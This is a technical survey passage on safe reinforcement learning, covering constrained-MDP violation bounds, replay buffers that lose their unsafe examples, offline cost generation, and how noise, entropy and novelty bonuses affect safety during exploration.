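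Stradi and colleagues' CV-OPS algorithm has a stronger guarantee and assumes only that some policy is strictly below the limit. It uses its first episodes to search for such a policy and estimate its margin, then runs S-OPS with both. The search may break the limit, but its length has a bound that does not depend on K. The total positive excess therefore also has a bound that does not depend on K, and with high probability all of the excess occurs during the search. The bound on the search length grows as 1/ρ⁴, where ρ is the best available margin, so halving ρ makes the bound 16 times larger.

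The algorithm in the more recent *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) also plans with a safety margin that shrinks over time. Its strong violation is nearly constant, and its individual policies converge, not only their average. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) gives an algorithm that plans with a slightly looser limit if the operator tolerates a small excess, and a slightly tighter one if not.

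### When the limit is also unknown

Zuo and He (2025), in *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, study agents that must learn their safety limit from noisy observations, such as the local speed limit after a car crosses a border. Their algorithm, SPOT, estimates the limit from a window of recent episodes that grows as training continues, then plans with either the low or the high end of the error range. If the estimated cost limit is 10 with an error of up to 2, the pessimistic version plans with a limit of 8 and the optimistic version with a limit of 12.

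Both versions have regret and violation of order √K, measured as signed sums, but their constants differ. Zuo and He conclude that pessimism reduces both violations and reward, and that optimism increases both. If the window covers all past episodes, one term of the pessimistic regret bound is larger by a factor of about √(SA), where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. With 20 states and 5 actions, that factor is 10. However, a larger upper bound doesn't prove a larger loss in practice. Zuo and He also suggest planning for a value between the optimistic and pessimistic ones, but they do not analyse this option in full.

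### Guarantees at every step

A limit on the expected cost of an episode lets safe steps offset dangerous ones. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, remove that credit as well. They give every state s a cost c(s) between 0 and 1 and a threshold τ, and add up the excess at every step:

step-wise violation = Σ max(0, c(s) − τ)

The sum runs over all T = HK steps of training, where H is the number of steps in an episode.

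Avoiding unsafe states requires looking ahead. A ramp with no exit before an unsafe loading yard is safe in itself, but every action on it leads to the yard. The algorithm SUCBVI, by Xiong and colleagues, therefore works backwards from the states it currently classes as unsafe. It marks any state from which every action might lead to a marked state, and repeats this for each earlier step. It initially treats every state as safe and identifies unsafe ones by entering them.

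The bound on total violation is of order √(ST) + S²AH². The second term accounts for actions that lead to a state they have never led to before. With 100 states (S), 4 actions (A) and episodes of 10 steps (H), that term is 4 million. Violation cannot exceed 1 per step, so the bound is uninformative for any run shorter than about 4 million steps.

Xiong and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better without prior knowledge. If an algorithm's expected regret is at most HK/24 on every problem, then on some problem its expected violation is at least of order √(ST). HK is the maximum possible reward, so the result applies to any algorithm whose expected regret never exceeds about 4% of that maximum. With 100 states and a million steps, √(ST) is 10,000.

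A rough calculation shows how a figure of that size can arise. Suppose the unsafe states exceed the threshold by only 0.01 and the cost readings are noisy. Telling a safe state from an unsafe one then takes about 1/0.01² = 10,000 visits per state, or a million visits for 100 states. If most of those visits are to unsafe states, each adding 0.01, the total violation approaches 10,000. Larger gaps are easier to detect, and if every unsafe state exceeds the threshold by at least a fixed gap, SUCBVI's violation stops growing with T.

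Keeping safety violations low can also increase regret. Xiong and colleagues construct problems that are easy to learn without a safety constraint, and show that any algorithm with sufficiently low violation must have regret of order √(HST) on at least one of them.

Guaranteeing zero violations at every step requires more knowledge than guaranteeing zero violations on average. Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023), in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*, achieve the stricter guarantee with a regret of order √K. Their algorithm is given a set of transitions already known to be safe, along with the states that can follow each action, but not the probabilities of reaching them. Shi and colleagues explain that an agent that didn't know which states can follow each action might avoid the best route forever because it wrongly believes the route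 could lead to an unsafe state, or might enter an unsafe state because it missed a real transition.

*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) returns to the milder assumption that a safe policy exists but is unknown. It allows violations during exploration and limits their total. The costs depend on the action as well as the state, and the regret bound varies with how hard the unsafe actions are to identify.

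### Choosing among the guarantees

The table lists each algorithm's requirements and guarantees. Regret is of order √K for every algorithm listed except that of Müller and colleagues, which has regret of order K^0.93.

| Algorithm | What must exist or be known | Total violation | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efroni and colleagues, OptCMDP | Some policy meets the limit | Order √K | Excess in each episode |
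| Efroni and colleagues, Lagrangian versions | Some policy is strictly below the limit | Order √K | Excess minus credit |
| Müller and colleagues | Some policy is strictly below the limit | Order K^0.93 | Excess in each episode |
| Zuo and He, SPOT | Noisy observations of the limit, and a policy strictly below it | Order √K | Excess minus credit |
| Liu and colleagues, OptPess-PrimalDual | The cost of some safe policy | Constant | Excess minus credit |
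| Stradi and colleagues, CV-OPS | Some policy is strictly below the limit | Constant | Excess in each episode |
| Liu and colleagues, OptPess-LP | A safe policy | Zero | Excess in each episode |
| Xiong and colleagues, SUCBVI | Some policy avoids all unsafe states | Order √(ST), plus a constant | Excess at each step |
| Shi and colleagues | Safe transitions and all possible next states | Zero | Excess at each step |

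Where harms can offset one another, a weak bound may be enough. Where they can't, as with collisions, the operator should ask for a bound on the positive excess. If a tested controller already exists, the operator has little reason to accept any violation of the expected-cost limit. Without one, a constant bound is better than one of order √K for a long training run, provided the operator can tolerate the initial search, perhaps in a simulator or a fenced yard. If a single unsafe step does lasting harm, only the guarantee in the last row of the table fits, and the main task becomes establishing which transitions are possible.

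### How SWEET explores from a safe baseline

*Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) shows how an algorithm can use a safe policy to collect varied data. In its reward-free framework, SWEET, the agent first explores without a reward and must then be able to compute a good policy for any reward and cost limit it is given. It therefore needs data on every action that could matter, including actions that the limit discourages.

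SWEET scales costs so that the total cost of an episode is at most 1. It starts with a baseline policy whose expected cost is at most d − κ, where d is the cost limit and κ is the safety margin. For example, if the limit is 0.10 and the margin is 0.04, the baseline's expected cost is at most 0.06.

1. The agent runs the baseline and uses the data to estimate how likely each next state is.
2. For any policy π, SWEET uses this model to predict a cost Ĵ_c(π) and calculates an error bound U(π). With high probability, the true cost is at most Ĵ_c(π) + U(π).
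3. SWEET sets aside part of the margin for random actions. If the agent acts at random with probability ε₀ on t chosen steps of an episode, its expected cost rises by at most ε₀t, because a random action can at worst turn a free episode into one that costs 1. Two steps at a rate of 0.01 add at most 0.02.
4. SWEET forms the empirical safe set, which contains every policy with Ĵ_c(π) + U(π) ≤ d − ε₀t, here 0.08. A policy with a predicted cost of 0.05 and an error bound of 0.02 qualifies. With an error bound of 0.04, it does not.
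5. From this set, SWEET selects the policy with the largest U, since that is where the model may be most wrong. The agent runs it with the small amount of randomness, and SWEET updates the model and repeats steps 2 to 5.

Early on, the error bounds are so large that SWEET can't certify even the baseline as safe. The safe set therefore contains only the baseline until the baseline's Ĵ_c + U falls below 0.08 − κ′, where κ′ is a further reserve. With κ′ = 0.01, the threshold is 0.07. If the model predicts a cost of 0.06 for the baseline, U must drop below 0.01 before the agent tries any other policy. Exploration ends when every policy in the safe set has a small enough U.

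The method does not require random actions. The version for small, finite problems uses none, because choosing the most uncertain policy already leads the agent to unfamiliar actions. The version for larger problems randomises two steps at a rate of κ/6, which is about 0.007 in this example.

The agent can learn about policies outside the safe set by following them rarely. Even if an unknown policy had the maximum cost of 1, following it in one episode out of 50 and the baseline in the rest would have an expected cost of 0.98 × 0.06 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.079, which is within the limit of 0.08. SWEET's error bounds are more cautious than this calculation, but its proof uses the same kind of mixture to show that the error for any policy is at most 2/κ′ times the largest error remaining in the safe set. With κ′ = 0.01, that factor is 200, so SWEET must learn the safe policies very precisely before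 this bound is useful for other policies.

### Why exploration can be safe and still cheap

The title of SWEET's paper claims that safe exploration requires almost no additional samples, while Xiong and colleagues prove that a learner with low regret must sometimes violate the safety constraints substantially. Both results hold because SWEET has the baseline policy and its safety margin, and the lower bound applies to learners that have neither.

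The two results also measure different things. SWEET's claim is about sample complexity, the number of episodes needed to learn a good model, and ignores reward lost during learning. Its safety condition limits the expected cost of each episode, so it allows a small chance of entering an unsafe state. Xiong and colleagues count every entry into an unsafe state. An algorithm can learn in few episodes and still violate this stricter condition. Their reward-free algorithm, SRF-UCRL, needs hardly more episodes than an unconstrained one when the required accuracy is high, but its violation is still of order √(ST) plus a constant.

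"Nearly no additional" also depends on treating the margins as constants. Without a safety limit, SWEET's bound for small, finite problems is of order HS²A/ε² episodes, where ε is the permitted loss of reward in the final policy. With a limit during exploration only, it becomes

(HS²A/Δ²) × (1/ε² + 1/κ²)

where Δ is the gap between the limit and the lowest cost that any policy can achieve. In the example, Δ is at most 0.10, so the factor 1/Δ² is at least 100. For ε = 0.1, the whole bound is at least 725 times the unconstrained one. For ε = 0.001 the κ term hardly matters, but the factor of 100 remains. Again these are upper bounds, and the true difference may be smaller.

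### What carries over to neural networks

Most of these algorithms are tabular, meaning they keep a separate count for every combination of state and action. A robot with a camera almost never sees the same image twice, so its counts would stay at one. The bounds can be enormous even for small problems. For ten states, four actions, ten steps per episode and a margin of 1, the leading term in OptPess-LP's bound on its opening phase is 40 million episodes, before constants and logarithms. In practice, the algorithms often perform better than their bounds. Müller and colleagues found the settings from their own theorem far too cautious and chose others by experiment.

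The version of SWEET for larger problems replaces the table with a low-rank model, in which a limited number of features determine the chances of each next state. The agent does not need to know the features, but it needs a finite list of candidate models that includes the true one, and a procedure that always finds the candidate that best fits the data. Training a neural network does not guarantee that the true model is among the candidates or that the best fit will be found. Shi and colleagues assume that costs and transition chances are linear functions of features given in advance, and Zuo and He say their work does not cover deep reinforcement learning.

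The hardest part of SWEET to replace is U, the error bound that keeps its exploration safe. Deep learning agents usually use the disagreement among several critics instead. This disagreement is not a proven bound, so an agent that follows SWEET's steps but uses it in place of U does not have SWEET's safety guarantee.

Testing a fixed policy is easier, because the number of test episodes needed does not depend on the number of states or on how the policy works inside. Suppose an engineer wants to use a neural network as the baseline, and its average cost in tests is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The engineer needs about 15,000 independent test episodes to establish with 95% confidence that the true average is below 0.06, according to Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average. The engineer has to repeat the test after retraining the network.

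## Deciding what data the replay buffer needs

Without a proven error bound, a deep learning agent's safety depends on a cost critic that learns from the replay buffer. Even a large buffer can lack the data the critic needs. The delivery robot could fill a million-transition buffer with 2,500 runs along the same detour and still have no data on the service lane or the two alleys.

### How gaps in the data turn into errors

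A neural network gives a prediction for every action, extrapolating from the examples in the buffer to actions that are missing from it. Suppose the robot has always driven straight on at a junction where ten other headings are possible. Each of the ten has a true future cost of 3, and the critic's predictions for them vary independently around 3 with a standard deviation of 1.

Training moves the policy towards actions with low predicted cost, and the lowest of ten such predictions is about 1.5 on average. The policy therefore tends to favour the heading whose danger the critic underestimates most. With a reward critic, the same process favours the action whose reward the critic overestimates most.

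The temporal-difference update then spreads the error to earlier positions, because it uses 1.5 instead of 3 as its estimate of everything after the junction. With γ = 0.975, the prediction for a position ten steps earlier is about 1.2 too low, even if the robot has passed that position thousands of times.

If the critic predicts too low a cost for a turn, a robot that keeps driving will take the turn, incur the cost and correct the prediction. The opposite error can last much longer. If the critic predicts too high a cost for a harmless turn, the robot avoids the turn and never collects the transition that would lower the prediction. A robot that trains only on stored data cannot correct either error. For this reason, *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the lowest hazard from the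 actions in its data rather than searching over all possible actions.

### The tandem experiment and what followed

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) showed in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that good data for one agent can be inadequate for another. They trained pairs of agents, identical except for their random initial weights, on Atari games. The active agent played and learned as usual, while the passive agent learned from the same batches in the same order but never played during training.

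The passive agent usually did much worse. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states, averaged over 57 games. In about 12 of the games, the passive agent's critic strongly overestimated some values.

To find the cause, Ostrovski and colleagues gave the passive agent the active agent's update targets. This eliminated the overestimation but left most of the performance gap. The update therefore amplifies the problem but does not create it. The gap narrowed when the active agent took more random actions. A larger buffer slowed the passive agent's decline without preventing it, and extra training on the same data made its performance worse.

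In one test, researchers copied a trained agent, froze the original and trained the copy on the original's play. The copy played well at first, but its performance collapsed in all but the easiest games. The frozen agent rarely took any action except the one it preferred, so the copy's errors about the other actions could grow without being corrected. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) partly explains how quickly this can happen. In its experiments, a single update on 32 transitions changed the preferred action in a significant share of all states.

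The gap shrank substantially when 10% to 20% of each batch came from the passive agent's own experience, and it disappeared when half did.

Later work has shown that variety can also hurt performance. In *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) had ten agents share one buffer, so that each produced only a tenth of its own training data. In most of 55 Atari games and three of four simulated robot tasks, the individual agents did worse than an agent that trained alone on the same total amount of data. Lin and colleagues distinguish coverage, which depends only on the data, from the distance between the data and what the current policy would do. They found signs that the wider coverage helped and that the distance caused the harm.

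*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on 31 tasks with DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and trains its policy inside that model. Passive agents again tended to do worse. Adding 10% of their own data at regular intervals generally restored performance, and about 6% was enough when the agents collected data only after the model's predictions had become unreliable. These tasks had no safety costs, so the percentages are only a rough guide for a safe agent, which also has to consider the damage each of its own runs might cause.

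### What kinds of variety matter

The delivery robot needs data from many states, such as different streets, speeds and amounts of traffic. It also needs data on several actions in each state, because it can learn little about turning left from a million examples of driving straight on. When the outcome of an action depends on chance, it needs many examples of that action. If a lorry turns into a crossing on one drive in 100, a robot that has crossed 20 times has an 82% chance of never having met one.

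The cost critic also needs examples from both sides of the safety boundary, such as turns that narrowly missed the service lane and turns that just entered it. A thousand transitions from the middle of the lane do not show where the lane begins. *Learning to be Safe* (2020) collects boundary data by choosing actions whose predicted probability of failure is just below the permitted threshold.

The simplest measure of coverage is a visit count. Chen and colleagues divided a small maze into cells and counted how often each one appeared in the buffer. The active agent reached the goal in testing, and the median count along its route was 650. The two passive agents failed, and the medians along their routes were 54.5 and 37. Visit counts require dividing states into sensible cells, which is hard for camera images. Counting states alone also doesn't show whether the robot tried more than one action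 in each.

State entropy summarises how evenly the data are spread:

H = −Σ p(s) ln p(s)

where p(s) is the share of the data from state s. If the robot spends 97% of its time on one street and 1% on each of three others, H is 0.17. The exponential of H gives the equivalent number of equally visited streets, here 1.2 out of 4. But entropy ignores which streets they are. Swapping the service lane for a harmless cul-de-sac with the same number of visits would leave H unchanged, although the cost critic would lose all its evidence about lorries.

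Measuring distance to the nearest neighbours doesn't require cells. For each new situation, the engineer finds the most similar stored transitions and measures how far away they are. A large distance indicates that the situation is unfamiliar, and including the action in the comparison also reveals untried actions. The weakness of this method is that the chosen distance may not reflect which differences matter. A shift of ten centimetres may be unimportant in the middle of a pavement but critical at the edge of the lane. Similarly, a cloud may change thousands of pixels in a camera image while a child changes only a few, so a distance based on pixels can give the cloud more weight.

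Another way to check whether the buffer needs more data is to measure a learned model's prediction error. Chen and colleagues divided the error on new runs by the error on stored runs, and collected more data when the ratio exceeded 1.35. The ratio tends to overstate the need for data, because unpredictable details can raise the error without affecting the task. Measuring it also requires new runs, which may be risky.

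None of these measures shows whether the buffer contains enough unsafe transitions. The engineer should count those separately, along with the number of different places and episodes they came from, because five hundred unsafe steps from one long collision are evidence about only one accident.

### A safe agent runs out of unsafe examples

A cost critic needs examples of danger, but an agent that has learned to avoid danger stops producing them. Suppose the operator forbids the service lane altogether and the robot learns to stay out. If the buffer holds a million transitions and discards the oldest first, the last example of the lane disappears after 2,500 safe runs. From then on, every sampled transition has a cost of zero. The data no longer keeps the predicted cost of the lane high, so the prediction can drift down until the robot tries the lane again.

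*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) described this cycle early on. In two simple simulated tasks, a standard deep Q-learning agent kept returning to catastrophic states for as long as it was learning. The paper compared the agent to a self-driving car that has to hit pedestrians periodically to remember to avoid them. Keeping all the data in the buffer only delays the problem, because the unsafe share shrinks as safe data accumulate.

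Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, warn that a safety critic can forget earlier failures and start to miss danger as unsafe events become rarer. Systems that block risky actions make unsafe examples rarer still. Early in training, data of every kind is scarce, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not effectively control the cost of exploration while the critics lack data.

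### How often a batch contains danger

Suppose 0.1% of the transitions in the buffer are unsafe. The chance that a random batch of 256 contains none of them is 0.999²⁵⁶, or about 77%. On average, the critic gets one unsafe example every four batches.

The engineer could instead draw 10% of each batch from the unsafe transitions, which gives about 26 per batch. To restore the original proportions, the update then has to multiply each example by a weight:

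- unsafe: 0.001 / 0.1 = 0.01
- safe: 0.999 / 0.9 = 1.11

With these weights, the 26 unsafe examples together count as much as 0.26 of an ordinary example, the same as under random sampling. The average update is therefore unchanged, but updates vary less between batches because every batch now includes a small correction from the unsafe data. Under random sampling, an occasional batch includes a large correction and the rest include none.

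Leaving out the weights gives unsafe transitions more influence on the critic's training, but it can also distort the critic's predictions. At the crossing where a lorry turns in on one drive in 100, the new sampling makes each unsafe transition 100 times as likely to be drawn and each safe one 10% less likely. About 53% of the sampled drives over the crossing would then be unsafe, and the critic would learn an immediate cost of 0.53 instead of 0.01. Its output could no longer be compared with the cost limit. If an action always has the same outcome, as when entering the lane always costs 1, extra examples do not change the average cost.

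*Replay For Safety* (Szlak and Shamir, 2021) uses this distortion deliberately. Where rewards vary widely, its method replays the worst outcomes more often, so the agent learns to avoid those risks. The paper proves that tabular Q-learning still converges if the replay probabilities converge, but to the values of the distorted problem. The method produced safer policies in two small grid worlds, where low rewards represented danger and there was no separate cost signal.

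Oversampling cannot create new information either. If a buffer of a million transitions has 1,000 unsafe ones, each unsafe one now appears about once in 39 batches instead of once in 3,900, so the network may memorise them.

### Choosing a replay method

Separate buffers address forgetting most directly, because new safe data cannot push out old accidents. Lipton and colleagues kept one buffer of danger states and one of safe states, and trained a "fear model" on equal numbers from each. After every catastrophe, they also added the states just before it to the danger buffer, so one accident supplied many examples. They used the model's predicted probability of catastrophe as a penalty on reward. On the simple tasks, the agent learned to avoid catastrophes indefinitely, and in the Atari game Asteroids it had fewer catastrophes and a higher score than the standard agent.

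Ju and colleagues use a similar design for a simulated four-legged robot. Their critic predicts whether the robot will fall within the next 25 steps, or half a second, and each batch has a fixed ratio of safe to unsafe examples. With a filter that adjusts risky actions, the robot completed more runs under disturbances than one trained with a standard safety filter. The ablation in their main text varies the critic's prediction horizon but does not test the buffers, so it's unclear how much they contributed to the improvement. *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2024) also stores unsafe transitions in a second buffer and trains two safety critics on both buffers. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) uses a memory of unsafe states to raise cost estimates near them.

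Prioritised replay draws surprising transitions more often. As *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, the probability of drawing transition i is

P(i) = pᵢ^ω / Σₖ pₖ^ω

where pᵢ is the size of its temporal-difference error plus a small constant, and ω, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the preference. Suppose one transition in 1,000 is unsafe and its error is 50 times as large as the others. With ω = 1, unsafe transitions make up 4.8% of the sample, about 12 per batch of 256. Correcting weights, which reach full strength by the end of training, offset the bias.

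Prioritised replay stops sampling unsafe transitions more often once the critic predicts them well, because their prediction errors shrink. If the critic later forgets them, the errors grow again, but the standard sampler updates a transition's priority only when it draws that transition, so the priority stays low until then. Prioritised replay also doesn't keep old accidents in the buffer.

If only the reward error sets the replay priority, a collision that barely changes the reward gets no extra priority. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) deals with costs that are nearly always close to zero but occasionally spike. It combines the reward and cost errors, with weights that depend on their relative size. Prioritised replay with a constraint cost goes back at least to *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*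 (2018), and *Data-Efficient Control Barrier Function Refinement* (2023) applies it to a function that keeps a controller within a safe set of states.

Hindsight replay speeds up learning when rewards are rare, according to Szlak and Shamir. If the robot sets out for the library and ends up at the canteen, the method stores the run a second time with the canteen as the destination, so the failed delivery becomes a successful example. Changing the destination does not change whether the robot entered the service lane, so the copy adds no new evidence about where the danger is. Hindsight replay is a reasonable addition for the reward critic, but it does not replace a store of unsafe examples.

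### Starting with offline data

An engineer can fill part of the buffer before the robot first drives, using logs from human drivers or an existing controller. Logs from experts alone are a poor choice, because experts rarely stray from a few good routes. Chen and colleagues treated the later half of an agent's training data as expert data, and passive agents that learned only from that half did worse than those that learned from all the data.

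Data from an agent that only explored helped passive agents on many tasks. On two difficult tasks, however, agents trained on this data did far worse than agents trained on task data, because much of the exploration data was irrelevant. On one of the two, in which a four-legged robot learned to run, weighting exploration and the task reward equally worked better than using the task reward alone.

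Safe logs can also include states that would lead to a crash if nobody intervened. Suppose the robot approaches a parked lorry at 3 metres per second, needs 3 metres to stop, and a supervisor switches it off 2 metres away. Every recorded state is safe, but the robot would have crashed without the supervisor. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, call such states "safe-yet-infeasible". A learner that treats all the logged states as equally safe may steer into them.

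PROCO simulates the accidents missing from the logs. A language model, instructed to err on the side of caution, turns a written description of the danger into a cost function. PROCO checks this function against the safe data and up to 100 real unsafe samples. It also learns a model of the robot's movements from the logs, runs the policy in that model with some random noise, and keeps the simulated runs that end in danger. The cost critic learns from these runs which logged states lead to danger.

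Xue and colleagues removed all unsafe data from the training sets of 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks and added PROCO to three existing offline methods. They counted a task as safe if its average cost, divided by 10, was at most 1.

| Method | Safe tasks, without → with PROCO | Average cost (divided by 10) | Average reward (normalised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0 → 15 | 10.70 → 0.60 | 0.50 → 0.14 |
| CAPS | 1 → 12 | 4.96 → 0.69 | 0.38 → 0.11 |
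| LSPC | 2 → 8 | 6.99 → 1.44 | 0.38 → 0.19 |

Safety improves a lot, but reward drops a lot too. A policy also counts as "safe" with an average cost of up to 10 per episode, which would be too much if each unit were a collision. Safety got worse when Xue and colleagues left out the simulated runs or the random noise in them, which supports the case for varied unsafe data. With the full set of real unsafe data, PROCO still improved safety but lowered reward somewhat, so it is most useful when the data contains few accidents. It also works only if someone can describe the danger in advance. By contrast, Keswani and colleagues trained on data that included unsafe runs, and their method met the cost limits on every task they evaluated.

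Too little data can make an agent too cautious to learn. Quessy, Richardson and East (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision*, trained an agent on demonstrations and then let it explore within a learned set of safe states. In a simple navigation task, the agent needed at least 125 demonstrations. With fewer, it often failed to reach the goal, and these failures shrank the safe set until the agent hardly left its starting position.

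The remedy, "optimistic forgetting", deletes the last 25 episodes if the agent's return over them was too low. The agent then learned from as few as 25 demonstrations. An engineer who uses this method with a cost critic should copy any violations to a separate buffer before deleting the episodes, since those episodes may include the only examples of danger.

Quessy and colleagues also compared data from hand-written controllers with data from an agent trained to behave in varied ways. Each dataset had 200 demonstrations, half reaching the goal and half deliberately breaking the constraint. The agent that started with the varied data took longer to learn to reach the goal, but after 50 episodes of its own it had a larger safe set. The evidence for safer exploration comes from heatmaps of one simple task. The agent that produced the varied data had trained for 4 million steps, and deliberate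 violations on that scale should be done in a simulator.

### Symptoms of a narrow buffer

Low training error doesn't show that the data has good coverage. In the tandem experiments, critics could fit their data well while making large errors about rarely tried actions, and the resulting policies failed. Engineers should therefore look at how the agent behaves.

| Symptom | Likely gap in the data | What to check |
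|---|---|---|
| Test reward falls while the critic's error on stored data stays low | Actions that the policy now prefers | Distance from those actions to the nearest stored ones |
| Measured cost is higher than predicted | Unsafe outcomes along the current route | Predicted and measured cost, run by run |
| Accidents return after a long quiet period | Old unsafe examples | Number and age of unsafe transitions |
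| The agent stays near its starting position | Successful runs | Size of the learned safe set over time |
| Agents trained on the same data choose different actions | Alternative actions in each state | Share of states where they disagree |

Other faults can look similar to a narrow buffer. An agent may also stay at its starting position because the Lagrange multiplier is too high, and measured cost may exceed the prediction because the traffic has changed. Adding a small batch of targeted data can help identify the cause. If predicted and measured cost agree again after a few dozen supervised turns at a suspect junction, the buffer probably had too narrow a range of data from that junction.

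## Choosing how the agent explores

A replay buffer holds only the experience that the exploration policy generates, so an engineer who knows which data are missing still has to choose how the agent will collect them. The usual methods add noise to the agent's actions, reward it for randomness or novelty, or steer it towards actions of uncertain value. These methods differ in the kind of variety they add to the buffer and in how often they put the agent in danger.

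### Noise added to actions

The simplest method adds a random number to the target policy's action. Suppose the delivery robot drives beside the service lane, and its action sets its distance from the lane at the next step. The target policy always chooses 20 cm. The exploration policy adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with a standard deviation of 10 cm, drawn anew at every step. The mean action is then two standard deviations inside the boundary, so the robot ends up over the boundary in about 23 of every 1,000 steps.

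| Margin (standard deviations) | Crossings per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 159 |
| 2 | 23 |
| 2.6 | 5 |
| 3 | 1.3 |

With a limit of 5 crossings per 1,000 steps, the robot therefore needs a margin of about 2.6 standard deviations. The engineer can move the target path out to 26 cm or cut the noise to just under 8 cm. A hard constraint requires a larger margin, about 3.7 standard deviations for a 95% chance of no crossing in a run of 400 steps.

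Noise gives the buffer many slightly different actions in places the robot already visits, but it is poor at reaching new places because independent moves mostly cancel out. If noise moved the robot sideways by a typical 10 cm per step, the robot would be only about 1 m off its path after 100 steps, whereas a steady push of 10 cm per step would take it 10 m. Noise that persists for several steps takes the robot further, but the violations it causes last longer.

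Gaussian noise is also equally likely to fall on either side of the mean. Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues (2019) call this wasteful in *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic*, because a policy changes gradually and its earlier versions have probably already tried the actions on the side it came from.

### Entropy bonuses

Soft actor-critic (SAC), the off-policy algorithm behind many safe methods, makes randomness part of the agent's goal. (The "actor" is the policy.) It maximises

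E[Σ γᵗ (rₜ + α H(π(·|sₜ)))]

where H is the entropy of the policy's action probabilities in the current state and α sets how much reward a unit of entropy is worth. The ideal policy for this goal chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the action's value including future entropy bonuses. Actions of similar value therefore get similar probabilities, and clearly bad actions become rare. Plain noise makes no such distinction.

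The entropy weight α affects safety as well as exploration, because even an action the agent rarely takes may be taken too often. Suppose that, after the cost penalty, entering the service lane scores 3 less than staying out. With α = 1, the robot enters on 4.7% of steps, or about 19 times in a run of 400. With α = 0.5, it enters about once per run.

Many versions adjust α automatically to keep the policy's entropy above a set minimum. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023) describes SAC-Lagrangian, which adapts both α and a second weight for safety. The two can work against each other beside the lane, because the entropy weight keeps the actions spread out while the safety weight penalises those that cross the boundary.

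An entropy bonus can also change what the agent finally learns. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) shows this with a two-step problem. In the first step, half of the action range leads to a good state and the other half to a bad one. In the good state, actions within a narrow band of width 0.2 earn a reward of +1 and all others earn −20. In the bad state, every action in a range of width 2 earns −1.

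The entropy of a uniform distribution over an interval is the logarithm of the interval's width. With α = 1 and ignoring discounting, the agent can act completely at random in the bad state, which adds 0.69 to the reward of −1 for a total of about −0.3. In the good state it must stay in the narrow band, where the entropy is −1.61, so the total is about −0.6. SAC therefore learned to go to the bad state, while PPO, used without an entropy objective, learned to go to the good one.

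Larger simulations by Zhang and colleagues showed both sides of this effect. SAC did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle, flying a quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot. These tasks have realistic dynamics and demand precise actions at a few moments. SAC did better on three other tasks, including one where PPO got stuck behind a wall it had to get around. When they made SAC ignore the bonus wherever it distorted the action values too much, its performance on the vehicle and quadrotor tasks mostly recovered. They offer this fix only as a test of their explanation, because it is hard to scale.

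None of these tasks had a separate cost limit, so the results show lost reward rather than extra violations. But a robot squeezing past a parked lorry also has few good actions, and a bonus for keeping more actions available would favour being almost anywhere else.

### Bonuses for novelty and surprise

An intrinsic reward is a bonus that the algorithm itself generates to encourage exploration. *CEM* (Yang and Spaan, 2023) notes that most of these bonuses measure how new a state is and are meant to affect learning only temporarily. A common form is b/√N, where N is the number of visits to the state so far and b scales the bonus.

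These bonuses can lead the robot to streets that noise would never reach, but they can also reward it for entering danger. Suppose b is 5 metres of reward, the Lagrange multiplier subtracts 2.5 metres per hazard step, and the service lane consists of 200 patches that count as separate states. The first three visits to each patch earn bonuses of 5, 3.5 and 2.9 metres, all above the penalty. Ignoring everything else, the robot can therefore gain reward by spending 600 steps in the lane.

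A safe agent makes this worse by avoiding hazards. The hazard zones become the least-visited places within reach, so they carry the largest exploration bonuses. The multiplier then has to outweigh both the bonus and the task reward.

Prediction-error bonuses reward the agent for reaching situations that a learned model fails to predict. They don't need visit counts, which helps with camera images. However, the bonus fades only where outcomes are predictable. Lorries come and go at random, so the robot could keep receiving a bonus in the service lane long after it has learned all it can there.

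*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* uses a pseudo-count, an estimate of how often the agent has visited similar states, to measure visits to remembered danger regions. It adds the result as an extra cost, which discourages the agent from returning to those regions.

### Spreading visits over many states

State-entropy maximisation rewards the agent for visiting states evenly, whereas SAC's bonus rewards random actions. A robot that jitters at random in one corner has high action entropy but low state entropy. *Task-Agnostic Exploration via Policy Gradient of a Non-Parametric State Entropy Estimate* (2020) trains an exploration policy this way before any task is known, so that it can help with many later tasks.

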